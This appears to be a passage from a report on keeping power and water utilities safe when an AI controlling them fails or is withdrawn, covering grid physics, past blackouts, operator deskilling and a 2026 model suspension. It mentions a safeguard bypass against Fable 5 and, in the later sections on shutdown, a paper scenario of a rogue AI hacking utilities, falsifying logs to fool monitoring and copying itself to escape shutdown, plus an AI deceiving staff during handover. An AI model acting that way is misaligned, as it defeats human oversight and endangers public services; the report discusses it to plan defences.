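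Germany used to require all small generators to disconnect if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz, just above the normal 50. Once the country had installed a large amount of solar power, a modest surplus of power could have switched off so much generation at once that the frequency would have plunged. Germany changed the rule, which meant altering hundreds of thousands of installations.

*Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), issued by the federal energy regulator FERC, made ride-through mandatory for large American wind, solar and battery plants. Owners of existing plants can apply for an exemption if their hardware cannot meet the requirement, and NERC must later report on how the exemptions affect reliability. Plants are also allowed to trip after more than four voltage deviations within ten seconds, since repeated disturbances can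 damage them.

The default has thus moved from fail-safe towards fail-operational, within stated limits. Spain's narrow margin between normal operation and disconnection showed that those limits matter as much as the default.

### Inertia, droop and load shedding

A grid has several automatic defences against a sudden loss of generation, and they work without any central computer.

Inertia acts first. Conventional generators are heavy machines that all spin in step with the grid's frequency. If generation falls short of demand, they supply the difference from their energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds for which that stored energy could supply the machines' full rated power $S$. After a loss of $\Delta P$ on a grid with normal frequency $f_0$, the frequency initially changes at the rate

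$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{\Delta P \, f_0}{2HS}.$$

For a loss of 3 GW on a 30 GW, 50 Hz system with an inertia constant of 3 seconds, this is

$$\frac{3 \times 50}{2 \times 3 \times 30} \approx 0.83 \text{ Hz per second}.$$

The frequency drops by 1 Hz in 1.2 seconds, to 49 Hz, where load shedding typically begins in Europe. This grace period is too short for any control room to act. If inertia doubles, the grace period doubles to 2.4 seconds. The example system is close in size to Iberia's, but a voltage problem caused the Iberian blackout. Iberia's inertia was adequate, and the panel's simulations showed that more would not have kept its grid synchronized with the rest of Europe.

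Governors, the devices that open a generator's steam or water valves as the frequency falls, respond next. They follow a proportional rule called droop. With a droop of 5%, a 5% fall in frequency, or 2.5 Hz, would move a generator from zero to full output. A fall of 0.25 Hz therefore raises its output by a tenth of its capacity. Each generator measures the frequency locally, so the generators share the response without communicating. Batteries and solar plants can follow the same rule if their inverters have the right settings and they have spare power.

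If generators with a total capacity of 10 GW have room to increase output, they must do so by 30% of capacity to replace the missing 3 GW. The frequency then settles 0.75 Hz low, at 49.25 Hz. But valves and turbines take time to respond, and if the extra power arrives steadily over six seconds, the frequency first falls by 2.5 Hz, which is far enough for many generators to disconnect.

Load shedding covers that gap. It disconnects customers in stages as the frequency falls past successive thresholds. It is fail-degraded, meaning that some people lose power so that the rest can keep it. EPRI notes that these schemes have tended to disconnect less load than expected in recent years. Rooftop solar is one reason. Cutting off a district that uses 50 MW and generates 30 MW relieves the grid of only 20 MW. If the district is generating 60 MW, cutting it off makes the shortage worse by 10 MW.

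### An alarm that stopped without warning

These defences limit the damage once a disturbance has begun. Human operators are supposed to stop most disturbances before these defences are needed, and to do that they must know the state of the grid. At 2:14 pm on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working and gave no sign that it had. The operators saw no new alarms and assumed that nothing was wrong.

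The investigation by a joint US-Canadian task force found that when the main server failed half an hour later, the backup server took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else, and soon failed too. Technicians restarted the machines but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three important lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring grid operators phoned with worrying reports, which FirstEnergy's staff at first discounted because their own system showed no problem.

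They recognized the problem less than half an hour before another major line tripped at 4:06. The failure then spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without power. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the spread.

The grid had a grace period of nearly two hours after the alarm failed, but for most of that time FirstEnergy's operators didn't know the alarm was down. A crash that blanked every screen would have been less dangerous because they would have noticed it. An AI that watches the grid and reports only problems would have the same weakness, because its silence could mean either that the grid is healthy or that the AI has stopped. A simple remedy is to feed it a test fault every few minutes and sound a separate alarm if it doesn't respond.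 The test has to cover every step up to the operator's screen, because FirstEnergy's alarms stayed down even when its servers were running again.

### What AI does on the grid

Most AI used in grid operation in 2025 and 2026 is advisory. Britain's system operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output in its control room. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI tool that analyses equipment outage reports for staff. Learned models that switch transmission lines by themselves, such as the shielded grid controller described earlier, mostly exist in simulations.

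Direct control is more common with batteries and small devices. Tesla's Autobidder software decides when large batteries should charge or discharge and sends them the commands. Kraken, developed by the British supplier Octopus Energy, chooses when customers' electric cars charge. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is machine learning and how much is conventional optimisation, but losing either would affect the grid in the same way.

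That effect depends on the time scale. In the first few seconds, losing an advisory AI changes nothing, because inertia, governors and relays do not depend on its advice. Losing an AI that commands batteries could matter immediately. Suppose a provider withdraws a system that controls 2 GW of batteries on the 30 GW grid above while all of them are discharging. If the batteries stop by default when commands cease, the frequency starts to fall at 0.56 Hz per second. If they hold their last command, the grid is safe until they run empty, perhaps all at about the same time. A better default is to reduce output to zero over 15 minutes while the inverters keep responding to the local frequency. This removes only about 2 MW each second, which governors and operators can easily offset.

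Over the following minutes, operators who have lost their AI adviser go back to conventional analysis tools. EPRI says that these tools typically run every five or ten minutes and that rapid switching can outpace them. On the morning of the blackout, Spanish operators made more than a hundred switching actions that affected voltage. A control room that relied on an AI for this work would have to switch less often and keep wider margins until the AI recovered.

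Over a period of hours, the main effect of losing the AI is a less accurate forecast. If solar plants are expected to produce 20 GW and the typical error rises from 4% to 6%, the error grows from 800 to 1,200 MW. Operators then need more plants on standby.

Over days, an AI can affect which plants are running at all. EPRI heard recordings in which Spanish transmission operators discussed a shortage of voltage control in the south and mentioned the market's cost ranking as an obstacle to bringing on more plants. Yet the grid had passed all the standard security calculations that morning. An AI that scheduled plants at the lowest cost, subject to the same calculations, would probably have accepted the same schedule. If it then failed at noon, its replacement would have too few suitable plants running, and the large gas plants could not start in time to help.

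Albustami and Taha address this problem without a learned model. Their method estimates the voltage at each relay after a possible event, predicts which relays would trip, and looks for a fast response that would prevent those trips. In their simulations, it flagged every event that caused further trips within the relays' response time. However, the method needs accurate data on relay settings, which nobody had for many small Spanish generators.

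### Defaults for each layer

| Layer | Default when the AI or central control is lost |
|---|---|
| Relays at power plants | Stay connected within a stated range and time; trip beyond it, or for a fault on the plant's own circuit |
| Governors and inverters | Keep responding to local frequency and voltage |
| Batteries under remote control | Move slowly to a preset output, with local frequency response still on |
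| Shunt reactors | Switch automatically on local voltage |
| Load shedding | Disconnect customers in stages, choosing areas where this will not worsen an overvoltage |
| Alarms | Signal their own failure through a separate channel |
| Dispatch and scheduling | Hold the last checked schedule briefly, then let operators take over with larger reserves |

The lower layers have to be fail-operational, because no substitute could take over in a second or two. Dispatch can be fail-degraded. Disconnecting a plant remains necessary as a last resort, but it is safe for the grid only while enough other plants stay connected.

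There is some evidence that automatic voltage control would help. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 during which 35 devices switched automatically and helped prevent a collapse. France has automated about half of its equivalent equipment. But badly coordinated automatic devices may switch too often or overshoot, so engineers have to test them together.

Plant owners may object that staying connected risks damage to their equipment for the benefit of others. That objection is fair where the hardware can't withstand the voltage, and a limited exemption is then reasonable. But exemptions add up, so a regulator should total the megawatts that could trip together at each voltage and compare that figure with the reserve, instead of judging one plant at a time.

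Holding the last schedule is safe only for a short time. If demand rises by 3 GW over an hour and nobody changes the schedule, the shortfall after five minutes is 250 MW. The 10 GW of responsive generators in the earlier example will cover that with a frequency drop of about 0.06 Hz. After an hour, the drop is 0.75 Hz and the generators may have no reserve left. Operators therefore have tens of minutes to start giving instructions by telephone, if the telephones work. In the Iberian blackout, some generators and local network companies lost voice communications.

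## Running by hand: Ukraine's power grid in 2015

Telephoned switching instructions are useful only if someone at the substation can carry them out. Three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine had such people in December 2015, when they lost control of their networks in a cyberattack that left about 225,000 customers without power. Crews restored the supply by hand within about six hours. The case involved no AI, but it is good evidence that a human crew can stand in for an automated system. But the crews had some advantages that a utility run by AI could easily lose.

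### Restoring the supply

On the afternoon of 23 December, intruders with stolen passwords took over the operators' workstations and remotely opened circuit breakers. The operators could see this on their screens but could not use their keyboards and mice. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert based on interviews at the companies, reports that the intruders operated breakers at more than 50 substations. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) gives a public count of at least 27 substations offline but describes it as too low, which it must be, because one company, Kyivoblenergo, reported 30 by itself.

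Field staff drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. At Kyivoblenergo, 80,000 customers lost power from about 3:30 pm, and the company had reconnected all of them by 6:56 pm. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, reported that all three companies restored service in three to six hours.

Restoring the control systems took much longer. The attack had wiped computers and damaged some of the devices that carried commands to substations beyond repair, so the companies had to replace those devices. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of the alert, described all three companies as still under "constrained operations" two months later. The worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks, according to *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S.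 grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016).

A distribution network can run by hand for months because a closed breaker stays closed. The SANS analysis mentions many cases in which a utility temporarily lost its supervisory system without any customer losing power. The danger is the next fault, which operators in the control room may not see and a crew has to drive out to fix.

The circumstances were also fairly favorable. December in Kyiv averages about −2 °C, but that day temperatures rose above 10 °C in much of the country. Hospitals and important government buildings already had backup generators, and many customers were used to power cuts. A six-hour outage during a hard frost, in a city that rarely loses power, could do far more harm.

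### What made it possible

The crews needed equipment they could work by hand. A crew can close a breaker in one action and leave, but dosing chlorine by hand is harder because someone has to keep measuring and adjusting. An AI-run utility will probably still have hand controls at first, but it may leave them out to save money when it next replaces its equipment.

They also needed enough people. If $S$ is the number of substations, $C$ the number of crews and $t$ the average time for one visit, including the drive, then restoring them all takes about

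$$T = \frac{S}{C} \times t.$$

Ten crews would need two hours to visit 30 substations at 40 minutes a visit (only the 30 is a real figure). Three crews would need six hours and 40 minutes. Staying in manual mode takes even more people. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, so 30 substations would need 126 people working 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. A company could staff only the most important sites, but even that is difficult if it has cut its field staff because the AI left them little to do. Crews shared by several utilities could also run short if those utilities all lose the same AI at once, as Waymo's remote agents did when many cars sent requests for help at the same time.

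The crews coped even though communications only partly worked. One company lost the telephone server that connected its offices and substations, and a flood of calls jammed another's call centre. A utility that loses only its AI should still have working telephones, although a subsequent blackout could disable them.

Finally, running the grid by hand required knowledge of the network. ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for this kind of emergency and credited their quick recovery to experience with manual operation. It warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation.

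An AI-run utility is weakest in its staff's practice at running the system by hand. The Ukrainian companies lost their remote controls but still had dispatchers who decided every day which breakers to open and close. When a utility's AI stops, its pumps, screens and telephones will usually still work, but its staff may not have chosen a setpoint for years.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with the hardest part of a job and takes away the practice they need to do it. Designers automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

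Experienced operators can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make the process swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic plant may control it like a beginner. They also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last correction. By the time a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so the job requires more skill than normal.

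Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to replace an AI doesn't get that time.

Watching the system is no easier. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staff also have little basis for judging whether a particular choice by the AI is wrong, since the utility installed it expecting it to choose better than they do.

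Bainbridge expected the problem to worsen because the people supervising automatic plants in 1983 had once run plants by hand, and their successors would never have learned how. If 8% of a utility's staff leave each year, half of those who ran the plant before the AI took over will have left after about eight years.

### Evidence from doctors and pilots

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, so other studies are needed to measure how much skill is lost. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. A computer switched it on for some days and off for others.

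The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have missed more adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

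A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
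|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after the AI was removed. But some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Polyp size is also a less well-tested measure of quality than the adenoma rate.

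Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If that also holds for utilities, staff would be at their worst just after the AI stops, which is when they have to take over. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The evidence is still limited, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

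Research on pilots helps show which skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two ever practised with all the automation off, but the group's ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. While descending towards the airport, the pilots missed 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on and 5 of 48 with it off, but the difference was not statistically significant.

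The pilots did worse at the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and deciding what to do next. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures after the researchers secretly turned off the warnings. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

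The study was small and used volunteers, and the copilot carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real one, did not give advice or point out problems. But Casner and colleagues note that a 1971 experiment had found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. If utility staff are similar, they will remember how to turn a valve but may be slow to work out which valve to turn, or what chlorine target to set when the river floods.

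All the pilots had learned to fly without the automation, and the Polish doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience. The studies therefore provide little evidence about Bainbridge's second generation, who will have worked with the AI from the start.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual.

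A utility loses some of the AI's savings whenever it operates without the AI. The table assumes that five crews share the shifts around the clock and that the AI saves the same amount every hour.

| Time without the AI | Savings lost | Practice per operator each year |
|---|---|---|
| One day a month | 3.3% | 58 hours |
| Half an hour in every eight-hour shift | 6.3% | 110 hours |
| One day a week | 14% | 250 hours |

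Half an hour per shift keeps operators familiar with the controls, but a whole day is better for practising how to manage a storm from beginning to end. A utility could combine the options in the first two rows and still keep about 90% of its savings, though it might need extra staff on the long days.

The Polish study suggests that hours of practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than any row of the table allows, yet their detection rate fell. The study did not test whether practice prevents skill loss, and the fall may have had another cause. Still, a utility should measure how well its staff run the plant on days without the AI and compare the results with records from before it was installed.

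Operators could also write down the setpoint they would choose before they see the AI's choice. This keeps them thinking about the plant and lets them compare their judgement with the AI's, without reducing the savings. It takes time, though, and Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because operators made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Doing the exercise only once or twice a shift would limit that problem.

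Simulators let staff practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to create on a real plant. Bainbridge says a very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly requires an accurate, and therefore expensive, copy of the controls. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of diagnosing problems as well as set responses. The Air France 447 crew had not been trained for the situation they faced.

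Rotating staff through a site that never uses AI lets them practise on real work. A company with ten similar waterworks could run one without AI and lose about a tenth of the savings AI brings. Each operator would spend about five weeks a year there, but would learn that site's pumps and river better than those of the other nine.

Exercises should also include the people who would do the physical work. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to isolate control systems and involving operations staff in plans for restoring the supply. An AI-run utility should therefore send crews to real sites, at night and with the usual telephone system off, because they won't discover a missing key or a seized valve by talking in a meeting room.

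Casner and colleagues note that pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but pilots may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity. A utility could apply a similar rule and count operators as fallback staff only if they have recently run the plant without the AI. If too few qualify for the night shift, the utility doesn't have a human fallback at night.

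### When a crew is too slow

The takeover time for a human crew has to include the time they need to understand the plant. Suppose staff take 5 minutes to notice that the AI has stopped, 15 to work out what the plant is doing and 10 to act. That crew would be too slow as the first response to any failure with a grace period under half an hour. It would be fast enough for a town with nine hours of stored water, but not for Richmond's basement, which had three minutes, or for a grid losing frequency, which has a second or two.

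Bainbridge set a similar limit. Manual shutdown can work if the process can wait several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. With a little less time, well-drilled actions may delay the harm while the operator thinks, but they require frequent practice on an accurate simulator. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide that response and a failure would be unacceptable.

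An AI-run utility can use an automatic fallback for the first minutes or hours and bring in the crew after that. The fallback has to keep the service safe for at least as long as the slowest crew takes to get ready, including on a holiday night when some crew members have to drive in. If no fallback can do that for part of the service, the utility should not give the AI control of that part.

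## When a working AI is withdrawn: the June 2026 suspension

Attackers wrecked the Ukrainian companies' systems, but a utility can also lose a working AI because its provider or a government withdraws it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disabled its two most advanced models for every customer less than five hours after a government order arrived. One of them, Claude Fable 5, returned to general use on 1 July.

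### From 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

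The Commerce Department responded with an export-control letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* records that the letter came at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. The order did not cover American users, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

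Outlook Business reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, but at least some users kept access for longer. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply at 9:58 pm and an error a minute later, when it was about 4 am on Saturday in Paris.

After the suspension, new sessions in Claude's own products ran on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Programs that called Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer platform also got an error, and developers had to switch them to another model themselves.

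A waterworks would probably be better off with the error than with an automatic switch to another model. A watchdog can detect the error and hand control to the conventional system on site. It would not detect the switch, and the works would be running on a model that nobody there had tested. If a session ends halfway through a job, such as washing a filter, the local controller has to be able to finish the sequence or reverse it.

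On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. A utility that relied on Fable 5 would have got back a slightly different product after 19 days and needed to test it again before giving it control.

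### Who lost access

Most of the customers who complained publicly were cybersecurity and technology companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes a former White House official as saying that many companies with access to Mythos were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspension also affected many large European companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access it had been promised but had not yet received. The technology companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview.

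The suspension is not known to have interrupted any water, medicine or electricity service. The closest link to such services was Project Glasswing, a programme for finding software flaws, which Anthropic had recently extended to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Losing a model would delay software repairs but not interrupt the services themselves. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, it went first to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. More than 100 companies and institutions were due to get it, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026).

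The suspension was a mild test because the models had been released only three days earlier, too recently for any utility to have handed them control of a plant, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The episode is good evidence of how quickly and widely a provider can withdraw an AI, but it provides almost no evidence of how much a withdrawal would harm a service that had relied on one for years.

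### Why spare copies do not help

Providers protect against breakdowns by running copies of a model on many machines. Suppose one copy is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If a second copy fails independently at the same rate, both will be down together for about 30 seconds a year. But if somebody withdraws the model for 19 days once a decade, that adds an average of about 46 hours of downtime a year. Extra copies do nothing to reduce this because the withdrawal affects them all.

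Nobody knows when a withdrawn model will return, either. In its statement, Anthropic promised only to restore access as soon as possible. Without a date, a utility's staff may be tempted each day to hold the last setpoints for one more day. It would be safer to set a deadline in advance, perhaps 24 hours, after which they act as though the AI will not return. The hospital in the earlier example, which had halved its reserve of vials because an AI forecast demand so well, should order the other half on the first day.

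Reading the export rules would not have warned anyone about the suspension. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent private letters like it to companies selling chips to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points out that the department's published opinions had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but a utility that needs to restore its chlorine dosing can't wait for a court ruling.

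### Four substitutes

A utility that loses its AI this way could switch to an older model from the same provider, a model from another provider, a model it keeps on its own computers, or conventional control. These fallbacks differ most in which withdrawals would leave them available.

| Substitute | One model withdrawn | All of one country's models withdrawn | All large AI models withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
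| Older model, same provider | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Another provider | Works | Works only if based elsewhere | Fails |
| Open-weight model on site | Works | Usually works | Fails |
| Conventional control | Works | Works | Works |

The older model was the easiest substitute in June, and Anthropic recommended it by name in its error message. It was available only because the order was limited to two other models. To use it as a substitute, the utility must also have tested it on the same job beforehand.

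Large European companies were already using several providers. Executives from Siemens, Renault and Orange described this approach to Marchandon in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Software can route requests from one model to another, and Respublica suggests that the same design could let a system degrade gracefully when a model becomes unavailable. But a second American provider might not have been a safe choice, because in the same month the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Models from different providers can also make the same mistakes, as discussed in the section on learned controllers.

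Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its provider cannot switch off a copy that a utility already holds. The best ones are Chinese and somewhat less capable than the leading models. DeepSeek, which makes some of them, estimated that it was three to six months behind, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Its V4 Pro cost $3.48 for a million tokens (small pieces of text) of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. A few months' lag hardly matters for choosing a coagulant dose. But the utility would need its own computers and people to maintain them, and its government might forbid a Chinese model in a waterworks. If the model turned out to be dangerous, its maker could not recall it, so every utility would have to remove its own copy.

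Conventional control is the only substitute in the table that works in every column. It is probably also the least efficient, and it needs the equipment and practised staff described in earlier sections.

### Replacing the AI or doing without it

Keeping a second AI ready protects supply. If one model becomes unavailable, another sets the doses or schedules the power plants, and customers may never notice. But a utility that always has a backup AI has little reason to maintain its old controllers or train people to run the plant without AI. After ten years, it could no longer stop using AI, even though it could replace one model with another overnight.

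That would matter if the reason for withdrawing one model applied to the others, as it arguably did in June. Anthropic found that several other models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what had alarmed the government. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new deployments of the most advanced models. The government didn't go that far, but it might want to if all large models shared a more serious flaw.

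Under the stop-or-continue rule, the more utilities depend on an AI, the more risk a government has to tolerate before it makes sense to withdraw the AI. Suppose a flawed AI could do 10,000 units of harm. If utilities can run without it and a general withdrawal would do only 100 units of harm, the government should withdraw it once the chance of the larger harm passes 1%. If the utilities have no other way to operate and withdrawal would do 5,000 units of harm, the chance has to pass 50%.

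On 14 June, when the models were five days old, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked the government to lift its ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The executives and Anthropic may well have been right, since government testers later agreed that the safeguards were very strong. But customers would make similar appeals if the danger were real, and those appeals would be much harder to refuse if towns depended on the model for drinking water.

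Being able to run without AI costs money. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that businesses are resisting even the lesser step of giving up foreign AI because they expect it to make them less efficient. A utility might have a choice between keeping a second AI on standby for $30,000 a year and keeping its old controllers, drills and extra crew for $150,000 (invented figures). If it expects a general withdrawal of AI once in a hundred years, the extra $120,000 a year pays off only if such a withdrawal would otherwise cost it more than $12 million. The harm to the town might be far greater, but the utility would not pay for most of it. Left to themselves, many utilities would therefore choose the second AI, even where the public would be better off with the old controllers.

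A utility can keep both a second AI and its old controllers, with the second AI taking over first and the controllers taking over if that AI is also unavailable. This gives customers good service during a short withdrawal and leaves the utility a way to stop using AI altogether. However, the old controllers would be needed so rarely that the utility might neglect them, as Richmond neglected its valve batteries. Its drills should therefore sometimes switch off both AIs.

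### When nobody can switch it off quickly

The June suspension was fast because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed the order. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that if an AI escaped its operator's control, neither US federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly enough.

The paper describes a series of escalating responses. People first have to detect the problem. They can then disconnect the AI from the network and revoke its passwords, or the developer can shut the model down, as Anthropic did. If that fails, the data centre's operator can turn off its computers. The last two steps are forcing network companies to cut the connections and disconnecting the data centre from the electricity grid.

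Each step can fail. In the paper's scenario, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The developer has no control over this version. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates logins that nobody has listed. It also sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

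Cutting an AI's power may not be a reliable last resort, because the rules for the electricity grid were not written for urgent disconnections. A court order could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). The authorities also have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so it could be in many more places. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that powerful systems run across several computers, so there is no single machine to unplug.

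Cutting a data centre off from the grid may not shut it down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Backup power is a form of fail-operational design, but it would also keep a dangerous AI running. The paper limits its argument to systems that can't quickly move to other computers. Cutting the power is unlikely to stop systems that can.

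Broader measures would do more damage. In a paper for the research institute RAND, Vermeer considered shutting down the global internet to stop an AI that had spread worldwide, and judged that acting at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient. A shutdown would also cut off every utility that gets its AI through the internet, including those whose AI had caused no harm.

A utility has a much easier task than a government because it only has to protect its own plant. It can disconnect the AI at the works, with a physical switch between the AI and the local controllers, wherever the AI is running. The switch must cover every route by which the AI can send commands, including remote-maintenance links, and staff should then change the controllers' passwords. None of this helps if the plant can't run once the switch is open. (The next section covers legal duties to provide a stop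 function.)

Faster shutdowns would make a working fallback even more important. Axios reported that OpenAI began working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems after its AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. If a provider used such procedures on a model that ran utilities, a false alarm could stop the model in seconds, before anyone had considered what depended on it.

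### Gradual handover or immediate stop

When there is a choice, a utility can hand control over gradually. It fills its tanks, brings in extra staff and moves one part of the plant at a time to the fallback. This avoids some of the mistakes that people make in a sudden changeover, but the AI stays in control for longer. Let $n$ be the number of days the handover takes, $q$ the chance each day that the AI does serious harm, $H$ the size of that harm and $A$ the extra harm caused by an abrupt switch. A gradual handover is better if

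$$n \times q \times H < A.$$

Suppose the handover takes 10 days, serious harm counts as 1,000 units, and an abrupt switch causes an extra 50 units. The two options break even when the AI has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm each day. If the AI is sound but out of date, that chance might be 0.01%, so the handover adds one unit of expected harm and avoids 50. If the AI has begun to give strange commands, the chance might be 2%. The handover then adds 200 units, and the utility should stop the AI at once.

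A legal ban usually resembles the first case. The June order was about what people might do with the models, and nothing in it suggested that the models would run a plant badly. If a waterworks had been using Fable 5 to choose its doses, another month of dosing would have added little to the risk that worried the government. The exemption of 26 June shows that officials can make exceptions, but it came two weeks after the suspension. They could write an exemption for essential services in advance, with a fixed handover period. A utility could also ask its provider for a contract that promises notice of any withdrawal, although this would not override a government order.

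The formula understates the risk of gradual handover if people suspect that the AI is working against them. It assumes that the daily chance of harm stays the same, but an AI trying to avoid removal could use those ten days to copy itself or create new passwords. Staff also could not trust its help with the handover, because its explanations for the settings it chose might be false. They would have to rely on sensors and records that it could not alter.

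Operators often will not know whether an odd command comes from a simple error or something worse. They can immediately take away the AI's control but let it keep making recommendations, which they compare with what the fallback does. This gives them time to investigate an AI that may be mistaken. If they have reason to think it is deceiving them, they should disconnect it completely, because even its advice could lead them to a harmful setting.

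A utility cannot choose why it loses an AI, so it has to be ready for an immediate stop. Once it can manage that, a gradual handover is easy. A utility that has planned only for a gradual handover may have to leave an AI it distrusts in charge until the fallback is ready.

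## What official rules require

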